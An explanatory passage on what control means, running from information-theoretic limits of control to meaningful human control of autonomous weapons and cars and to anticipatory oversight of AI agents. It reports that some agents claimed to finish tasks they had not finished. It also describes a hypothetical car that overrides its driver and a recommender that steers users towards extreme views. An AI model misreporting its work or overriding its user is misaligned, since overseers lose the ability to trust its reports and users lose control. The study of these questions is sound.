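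The instructor who always brakes scores zero, like the haphazard one, yet the car hits nothing. He may have an excellent reason for his policy, since he knows this learner misses hazards. His braking responds to that fact about her but not to the individual junctions. The policy works so well because unnecessary braking does no harm in this example. If it caused a rear-end collision one time in 20, he could expect 4.5 collisions and the attentive instructor only 1.05.

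Influence can also be measured in bits. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd hold the starting situation fixed and ask how much information the controller's act carries about the outcome. By this measure, an instructor who brakes at a hazard half the time has 1 bit of influence. An instructor who always brakes has zero bits because his act never varies, even though his pedal works equally well.

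*Empowerment*, a measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, avoids this problem. It is the most information that an agent's actions *could* carry about what the agent later senses, across all ways of choosing those actions. If the instructors can sense whether the car has hit something, all four have 1 bit of empowerment over collisions at a hazard and none at a clear junction. Empowerment therefore measures an agent's capacity to make a difference, regardless of its aim or how well it uses that capacity.

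### What a controller has to know

In 1956 the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, stated the *law of requisite variety*, which limits a controller's ability to keep an outcome steady by the number of different responses it can make. Suppose a side wind can have any of nine strengths, a steering wheel has only three positions, and for any one position, different winds leave the car in different places. The driver must use at least one position for three or more of the winds, so the car can end up in at least three places, however well the driver steers. In general, D disturbances and R responses lead to at least D/R different outcomes, so a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to keep the outcome the same every time.

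The law assumes that the same response leads to different results when the disturbances differ. Braking at a junction prevents a collision whether or not there is a hazard, so the instructor who always brakes needs no variety of responses.

Chin and colleagues use "requisite variety" more broadly, to include having enough force, being able to intervene often enough, and being willing to use the available responses. One of their examples is a court swamped with fake evidence that people generated with AI. The court, like Sally with the haphazard instructor beside her, can lose control even though nobody else gains it.

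Variety is not enough, since the woman who didn't know the combination of her aunt's safe could dial all 1,000 of them. Touchette and Lloyd proved in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) that a controller's knowledge also sets a limit. They compare *open-loop* control, which acts without regard to the state of the system, with *closed-loop* control, which first gathers information about that state. If ΔH is the amount by which a controller reduces the system's entropy, then

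ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C),

where ΔH(open) is the best reduction that open-loop control can achieve. Each bit of information about the system is therefore worth at most one extra bit of reduction.

Touchette and Lloyd describe a controller that can either keep or flip a binary digit. Herzig and Troquard's blind man has the same choice, since he can flip a light switch or leave it alone. If the light is equally likely to be on or off, there is 1 bit of uncertainty. Flipping the switch only swaps the two possibilities, so he cannot reduce the uncertainty without information. If he touches the bulb, he gains 1 bit, and he can make sure the light is on by flipping the switch only when the bulb is cold. If touch misleads him one time in ten, he gains only 0.53 bits, and the light ends up off one time in ten. If there were a separate "on" button, he could press it and would need no information.

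The limit holds because a controller who has looked at the system is like an open-loop controller who faces fewer possibilities. Looking reduces the average uncertainty from H(X) to H(X) − I(X;C), and her next action can reduce it further by at most the best open-loop amount. In their later paper, Touchette and Lloyd specify that this amount is the largest reduction possible from *any* initial range of possibilities, because a look may leave her with a range on which some fixed action works unusually well.

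They also prove that an open-loop controller who chooses between actions at random never reduces entropy more than one who sticks to the best single action. Choosing at random can even increase entropy. Suppose the light is already on nine times out of ten. If the blind man leaves the switch alone, the entropy stays at 0.47 bits, but if he tosses a coin to decide whether to flip it, the entropy rises to 1 bit. This supports the thesis that random influence is not control, at least for people who want an orderly result. Choosing at random might help someone who wants disorder, such as the woman who waved her arms to cause a traffic jam.

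A controller needs a steady supply of information to keep a chaotic system in place, because small errors grow at every step. If every available action doubles the error, the controller has to gain at least one bit per step to stop the error from growing, since one bit halves the range of places where the system might be. According to Touchette and Lloyd, a controller that doesn't know the system's position "merely acts as a perturbation". In one of their simulations, a controller that had this information kept a chaotic system near an unstable point for 100 steps, and the instability returned as soon as they switched the controller off.

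Researchers have since applied similar ideas elsewhere. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions that the number of signalling events limits how well a living cell can control fluctuations in its molecules. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis from entropy to a wider class of cost functions.

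Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control requires more than limiting entropy. Suppose the blind man wants the light on but mistakenly thinks that a hot bulb means it is off. He flips the switch when the bulb is hot and leaves it alone when it is cold. The light always ends up off, even though he has used a full bit of information to remove a full bit of uncertainty.

### Changing what the act does

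The passenger cannot tell from the notes whether the instructor always brakes on purpose or his bag is wedged against the pedal. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a test that distinguishes the two. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. Suppose a mechanic connects the instructor's brake pedal to the accelerator and tells him so. An instructor who was braking to prevent collisions will stop pressing the pedal. The bag will keep pressing it, and an instructor who presses at random and doesn't care what the car does will carry on as before.

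Kenton and colleagues want to exclude accidental success. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for reducing the flow of water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. There is a 90 per cent chance that some cheese is on the right and a 10 per cent chance that it is on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose 75 per cent of the time and slides the opposite way otherwise. It therefore has a 70 per cent chance of getting the cheese if it chooses right and a 30 per cent chance if it chooses left. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slides the opposite way 75 per cent of the time, these figures swap. A mouse that has learned about the change and wants the cheese will choose left.

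A further experiment can show what the mouse cares about for its own sake. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to how slippery the floor is, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because it would carry on as before if somebody converted the heater into a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. This is a good explanation of where a thermostat's direction comes from. They treat most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning (a form of trial and error with rewards) likewise, because a trained system usually won't adapt unless somebody retrains it.

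The test can also reveal that a system is pursuing something its designers hoped it would ignore. A content recommender might push users towards extreme views because this makes their clicks easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for actual clicks. But if the designers build the model from data about past users, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model, and therefore what the system recommends. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a system built this way could still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

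Their method is guaranteed to identify agents correctly only under strong assumptions, including that agents always choose the best policy and can respond to every change the experimenter makes. Real people learn slowly and make mistakes. Pettit's father would fail the test as long as he didn't notice the effect of his advice, even though he had an aim all along.

Kenton and colleagues borrow from Dennett the idea that an agent is "moved by reasons", but they mean motivating reasons, where the agent acts because it expects a result that it wants. An instructor who presses the pedals to make Sally fail her driving test meets this definition as easily as one who wants to get her home safely.

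### Models of the world

An agent can adapt to a change in what its actions do only if it knows something about how the world works. In 1970, Conant and Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the theorem shows much less than its title suggests. It shows only that there is an optimal regulator whose response is a fixed function of the system's state, and that function may be as trivial as "always brake".

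Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result about agents that do nearly as well as possible across a large range of changes in their environment. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a new ward, where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. She can't experiment on them. To keep making good decisions there and on many other wards with different treatments, she has to know how each treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

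The proof shows how to recover an approximate causal model of the environment from such an agent's decisions alone. We imagine mixing changes to the environment in varying proportions, and note the proportions at which the agent switches decisions. From enough of these switching points, we can work out which things cause which, and with what probability. The closer the agent's decisions are to optimal, the more accurate the model.

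The theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every relevant part of its environment, but allows it to know which change has occurred. It covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as diagnoses, so it doesn't apply to driving. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this restriction.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that affect their environment and can achieve sequences of up to *n* smaller goals, with a success rate at most a fraction δ below the best possible.

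To see how the proof works, suppose that braking on a certain wet bend stops the car in time with probability *P*. We offer a driver two ways to win a prize. She can turn left at the start, brake on the bend 100 times, and stop in time on at most *k* occasions. Or she can turn right at the start, brake on the bend 100 times, and stop in time on more than *k* occasions. A competent driver will turn towards whichever result is more likely. If *P* is 0.9, she will turn right when *k* is well below 90 and left when it is well above 90. We can therefore estimate *P* from her first turn, without asking her anything or watching the car on the bend. The theorem guarantees that

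|estimate − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

If *P* is 0.9 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.14 of the truth for sequences of 11 goals and within 0.045 for sequences of 101.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all reachable from each other, and rules that don't change. It also assumes that the agent can see the whole state and never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these last two assumptions. So if δ is less than one half, an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by acting randomly, though its choices are a less precise guide to what it has learned.

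An agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action is an exception. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that even when such an agent is optimal, it need not have a model that anyone could recover from its behaviour. Roughly, it has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely.

These theorems show that a capable agent's policy contains information about its environment, not that the agent consults this information when it acts. They also concern agents that can pursue a very wide range of goals. The instructor who always brakes has only one goal, and he can achieve it at all 100 junctions without knowing where the hazards are. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model only needs to capture the properties relevant to its purpose. Even a very capable agent may know little about rare events, because the relative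 error in its model can be large when *P* is close to zero. For example, a driver might succeed at almost everything she tries and still be badly wrong about the chance of a burst tyre.

### Definitions that leave out normative reasons

The philosopher Christian List does not measure control in bits but asks what makes a difference to an action. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, holds that a person controls an action if a mental state of hers, such as an intention, is its difference-making cause. This requires that two things be true:

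1. If she did not have the intention, she would not perform the action.
2. If she had the intention in other similar circumstances, she would also perform the action.

Suppose I raise my arm in a committee meeting because I intend to vote "yes". Without that intention I would have kept my arm down, and with it I would have raised my arm even if I had been sitting in a different chair. My intention explains the action better than the exact state of my brain does, because many slightly different brain states would have had the same result. List says that an AI system controls its actions if they vary systematically with its goals and its representations of the world, and if these explain what it does better than the details of its algorithm do.

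The second condition resembles Shepherd's requirement that an agent be able to repeat her success. It also helps with the case of Davidson's climber. If the climber's wish to be rid of the other man would seldom make his hands slip in similar circumstances, the wish is not a difference-making cause of the drop.

List's account is about control of actions, so it doesn't settle which outcomes a person controls through those actions. The haphazard instructor intends each press of the brake and would not press it without that intention. He therefore controls the pressing, but this leaves open whether he controls the collisions. We also can't simply apply List's two conditions to outcomes, because they don't require the outcome to match what the person wants. A father's wish that his son study law could be a difference-making cause of the son going to art school.

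Chin and colleagues do include a direction, because they define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They add that this reliability must not come from chance alone. A person can win the lottery without cheating, but nobody can do it reliably. The attentive instructor meets their definition if his goal is to prevent most of the collisions, and the haphazard one does not.

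The instructor who always brakes is a harder case for Chin and colleagues. He sets a goal and reliably achieves it, so he seems to meet their definition. But they also say control needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and he senses nothing about the hazards. They could reply that he has noticed how badly the learner drives and would change his policy if she improved. This seems right, and it explains why the wedged bag is not in control. But it means a controller needn't keep checking what she controls, as long as she would notice if her policy stopped working.

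Neither List nor Chin and colleagues mention normative reasons in their definitions. On both accounts, a man who speeds down a narrow street to frighten his passenger can be in perfect control. We could measure how well someone responds to normative reasons by letting X stand for whether there is sufficient reason to brake and calculating the mutual information as before. But we would first have to decide which facts are reasons, because if X stood for the beat of the song on the radio, the driver who taps his brake in time with it would get a perfect score.

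## Human control of machines as reason-responsiveness

An autonomous weapon may select and attack a target hours after anyone last touched it. Campaigners and many governments have therefore demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but the demand became popular before anyone had worked out what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed an answer based on Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control. They treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. Fischer and Ravizza ask whether a person's deliberation responds to reasons and whose it is, and we can then ask the same two questions about the people and the machine together.

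### Tracking and tracing

The *tracking* condition says that the whole system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however much machinery stands between the people and the result. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that you know something only if your belief would have changed with the facts. Suppose you watch Federer beat Nadal on television and think you are seeing this year's Wimbledon final. Rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing last year's final instead. After you switch off, play resumes and Federer wins again. Your belief that he is the champion is true and you had good grounds for it, but it isn't knowledge, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

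To be under human control, a weapon system has to track both the facts and its commanders' reasons. If there were children at the target, the system would have to detect them, and if their presence gave its commanders a reason to call off the attack, the system would have to abort it. It need not do either perfectly, but it must do both reliably enough for the purpose.

A system can have a good record without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not. Its answers on those photographs carried a lot of information about the animals. The mistake would show only in photographs that broke the pattern, such as one of a husky in snow.

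The *tracing* condition replaces Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Nobody meets this condition if the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

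As with Fischer and Ravizza's condition about resentment, one can doubt that accepting responsibility is part of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include it for the practical reason that they want somebody to be motivated to prevent harm before it happens.

### A button without control, and control without a button

The theory is meant partly to explain why keeping a person "in the loop" is not enough for human control. Suppose a weapon fires only when an operator presses a button, and she presses it by reflex whenever a light comes on. She has complete influence over each attack, since nothing happens unless she presses. But if the light comes on for a school bus as readily as for a tank, she will press for both, so she contributes no more to the choice of target than a wire from the light to the trigger would.

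An operator who thinks before acting may still lack control over part of the outcome. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, retells a case about Herbert, who has the final say over hiring at his company. An accredited AI system recommends rejecting April, and he rejects her. Herbert doesn't know that the system is biased against Black women, and it doesn't give reasons for its recommendations. He could have hired April, and he would have objected to the bias if he had known about it. He therefore controls whether she gets the job, but not whether the company's hiring is fair.

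Conversely, a system may be under control while nobody is operating it. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda, a legal scholar, replies that commanders can keep control by following proper targeting procedures beforehand, so that they send a weapon only where it will behave as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a controller needn't be close to the result in space or time, but they doubt that following existing procedures is enough. A commander would have to know, among other things, how well the weapon can comply with the laws of war in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether her staff could switch it off quickly. They also thought in 2018 that the robots available then could not make the distinctions an unsupervised attack requires.

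People can also gain control by simplifying the machine's surroundings. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control on a road that cyclists can't enter. A controller needs less information when fewer situations call for different responses, as with the instructor who prevented every collision by always braking.

### Near reasons and distant reasons

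Cars that switch between human and automatic driving raise the question of which of the driver's reasons the car should respond to. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange reasons by how closely they bear on what the car does. The intention to brake now is a near reason. The plan to get home safely is more distant, and traffic laws and social norms are more distant still. An intention can be near even when the response is delayed, as when somebody on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater and the vehicle responds about 14 minutes later.

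They apply the distinction to a fatal crash in 2016. A Tesla was driving itself on "autopilot", which required the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. Its sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing in front of it, and the driver, who had ignored several warnings to take the wheel, did not brake. The car would have stopped if he had braked in time, so it responded to his near reasons as well as an ordinary car would.

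But the driver also wanted to arrive alive, and the car failed to respond to this more distant reason. It did not detect the lorry, and it had no way to deal with a driver who was not paying attention. It could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane when he ignored the warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more control. This seems right. Pettit's traveller similarly has more control over his spending while a friend keeps his passport.

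They illustrate how a future car might choose between conflicting reasons with a simple rule:

1. Respond to a near reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, respond to the nearest.

Lucy dislikes her car's autopilot, so she is driving herself home in thick fog. The car lets her steer until she is about to hit a wreck she can't see, then swerves around it. She intended to drive straight on, but this conflicted with her plan to get home safely. John reaches the same wreck with his autopilot on. He sees that he ought to stop and help, but he is tired and presses the accelerator. The car disables his pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because the legal duty to rescue is a more distant reason than his plan to go home.

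Lucy's car takes the wheel from her to do what she wants. John's car serves the aims of the lawmakers, so John has lost control of it, although human beings still control it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept this, and say that a different rule could give more weight to the user's wishes. Their rule also gives the right answer only if the list of distant reasons is complete. If the list left out the traffic laws and John's most distant reason were his plan to be punctual, the rule would require the car to drive through red lights.

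### Whose reasons, and which kind

Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that the theory's supporters have mostly described motivating reasons, such as intentions and plans, when they ought to require machines to track normative reasons. Someone may intend to steer right, for example, when there is no good reason to do so. His argument starts from Fischer and Ravizza. A person with an irresistible addiction acts on motivating reasons, since she wants the drug's effects and believes that taking it will produce them, but she cannot act on the good reasons for stopping. She therefore lacks control, even though she responds to her own motives.

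This matters for the example of a commander who, to gain a military advantage, knowingly uses a weapon that can't obey the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the weapon tracks her reasons, though the reasons are bad, and that she is plainly to blame. If only normative reasons count, the weapon seems to be outside meaningful human control, even though it does exactly what she wants. Fischer and Ravizza's theory suggests a solution. It requires a capacity to respond to good reasons, which the commander has, since she could have held the weapon back to protect civilians. She and the weapon together can therefore be responsive to normative reasons that she chose to ignore.

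Veluwenkamp also argues that normative reasons make it harder to say who is responsible:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a machine causes harm.
2. The tracking condition is supposed to help, by identifying the people whose reasons the machine tracks.
3. If every normative reason is a reason for everybody, as classical utilitarianism implies, then no such reason belongs to the operator and not to the designer.
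4. So, if utilitarians are right about reasons, the tracking condition can't help.

One could deny that all reasons are shared in this way, or return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody. Veluwenkamp prefers to drop the second step and use only the tracing condition to determine who is responsible.

Motivating reasons are still useful for identifying who is in *control*. We changed one person's wishes at a time to find out whether the paralysed reader or her nurse controlled the turning of the pages. We can do the same with the operator and the designer of a machine, and the test would work even if both had exactly the same normative reasons.

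A machine that tracked only normative reasons could also be overbearing. Kozlovski imagines a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is not obvious that the car should refuse. But if he told it to run over his neighbour's flower bed in revenge, most people would want it to refuse.

### When reasons do not settle what to do

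Even if a machine weighed every relevant reason correctly, the reasons would sometimes not favour one option. Kozlovski borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Suppose neither career is better. They don't seem exactly equal either, because if they were, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice, and it usually wouldn't. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination*.

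He argues that neither tracking normative reasons nor ranking reasons by distance solves the problem. Normative reasons are often the ones that leave the choice open. The two careers are equally distant plans, so a rule that favours the more distant reason gives no way to choose between them.

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that in such cases a person can commit herself to one option, and so give herself a new reason to choose it. If a careers program picked law for her, its advice would be consistent with all her reasons, but she would lose the chance to make that commitment. She would control whether she got a suitable career, but not which one. The program could avoid this by telling her that her reasons don't settle the matter and leaving the choice to her.

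To do that, it would first have to recognise that none of the options is better than, worse than or equal to the others. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that AI agents that work by optimising several objectives can't recognise this, because of how they are built. If so, they would treat a hard choice as an ordinary one, and nobody would know that a decision had been needed.

### Control gaps

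In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) distinguish two senses of "control". An agent has *causal control* of a result if it brings the result about, which is close to influence. It has *moral control* if it can recognise moral reasons and act on them, which is what Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control. A *control gap* exists when an agent's actual control falls short of the moral control it ought to have or, if it is a machine without moral understanding, ought to imitate.

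They use risk to decide how much control an agent ought to have. A drunk driver has a control gap because he exposes other people to unacceptable risk, even if he gets home without hitting anybody. A sober driver who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes doesn't necessarily have one. The acceptable risk may be lower for a machine than for a person, since we might forgive human weaknesses that engineers could have designed out of a machine.

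Most writers on the subject have worried about *responsibility gaps*, in which a machine does something that deserves blame but there is nobody to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think this idea is incoherent. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can't be a reason to do what is impossible. They add that people often overlook indirect blame. The engineers who negligently designed a self-driving car may be to blame for a crash that happens years later and miles away. (In a later paper, Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes replacing the idea with two others, difficulty in identifying who is to blame and misalignments of control.)

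According to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, we can close a control gap by making the machine a moral agent, giving its operators meaningful control, adding safety devices, or restricting where it operates. The last two reduce how much control the machine needs. For example, keeping a drone away from towns makes it less dangerous without making it, or anybody else, more responsive to reasons. Closing a control gap can therefore make a machine acceptable without giving anyone closer control over what it does.

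### Overseeing an agent in advance

Supervising each decision is especially hard when an AI agent carries out a long series of actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the head of a research group whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving every reply would defeat the purpose of having a secretary, but if she only looked at overall patterns afterwards, she would discover some kinds of harm too late.

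The secretary might respond perfectly to near reasons and still fail her. Each time it declines a meeting, there is a good reason, such as a full diary. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week it turns away mostly students. She cares about supervising them and would have objected had she seen the pattern.

Baum and colleagues propose that she exercise control mainly before the agent acts, by writing a *normative agenda*. The agenda states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations matter, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She then inspects what the agent has done and revises the agenda. After the week of declined meetings, she might add that requests from students take priority over those from journalists.

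This gives her control only if the agent's behaviour changes when the agenda changes. If it doesn't, she is like the conscientious instructor whose brake pedal had come loose. Baum and colleagues say that people should put off using high-risk agents until the technology can support this kind of oversight. They cite a study of agents in use, some of which reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. An overseer who relied on such reports would revise her agenda based on false information.

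The proposal includes a reply to Veluwenkamp. Even if confidentiality is a reason for everybody, this woman's role in the institution makes it her job to protect it here, and so makes the reasons in the agenda hers. This plausibly explains why she has to answer for what the agent does. Baum and colleagues go further and hold that she must answer for harms within her role even when she was not at fault and could not have foreseen them. She then owes people an explanation, though not necessarily an apology. But she does not control such harms, so her duty to answer for a harm isn't evidence that she controlled it.

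They also admit that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control. An overseer might sign off the records every Friday without reading them, just as the operator pressed her button whenever the light came on.

### Whether people override the right decisions

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sarah Sterz and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions that a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively. Each condition corresponds to a fault in one of Sally's companions in the car with dual controls.

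- *Causal power*: she can change what the system does or the effects it has. The instructor with the loose pedal could not.
- *Epistemic access*: she understands the relevant parts of the situation. The instructor with the box on his lap could not see the road.
- *Self-control*: she can decide what to do and carry it out. The passenger whose foot slipped did not decide to brake.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to do what her role requires. The instructor who tried to make Sally fail her test did not.

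Because the list includes epistemic access, knowledge is part of effective oversight on this account, whether or not Levy is right that knowledge is part of control. An override button gives people only causal power. To find out whether they use it well, we have to check whether the decisions they override are the system's mistakes.

Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The results imply the following rates.

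| Radiologists | Rejected a correct suggestion | Corrected a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 18.7% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 17.7% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists were about as likely to change a correct suggestion to a wrong rating as to correct a wrong one. They may have noticed more of the errors, since they could also replace one wrong rating with another. If they had accepted all 40 suggestions, they would have been right 70 per cent of the time. By a rough calculation, they were right about 62 per cent of the time, and the very experienced radiologists about 71 per cent. All of them could reject a suggestion, so the difference probably came from how well they could read a mammogram.

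Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found something similar in real bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). Judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers developed statistical methods to estimate how accurate the overrides were. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, and seem to have made more use of relevant information that it lacked.

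Most of these judges presumably had reasons for each override. Some may also have cared about things other than predicting misconduct, such as mercy, which an override can serve even if it makes the predictions worse. But for preventing misconduct, most of the overrides were like the presses of the well-meaning instructor who couldn't see the road. They changed what happened to the defendants, but they were no more likely when the algorithm was wrong than when it was right.
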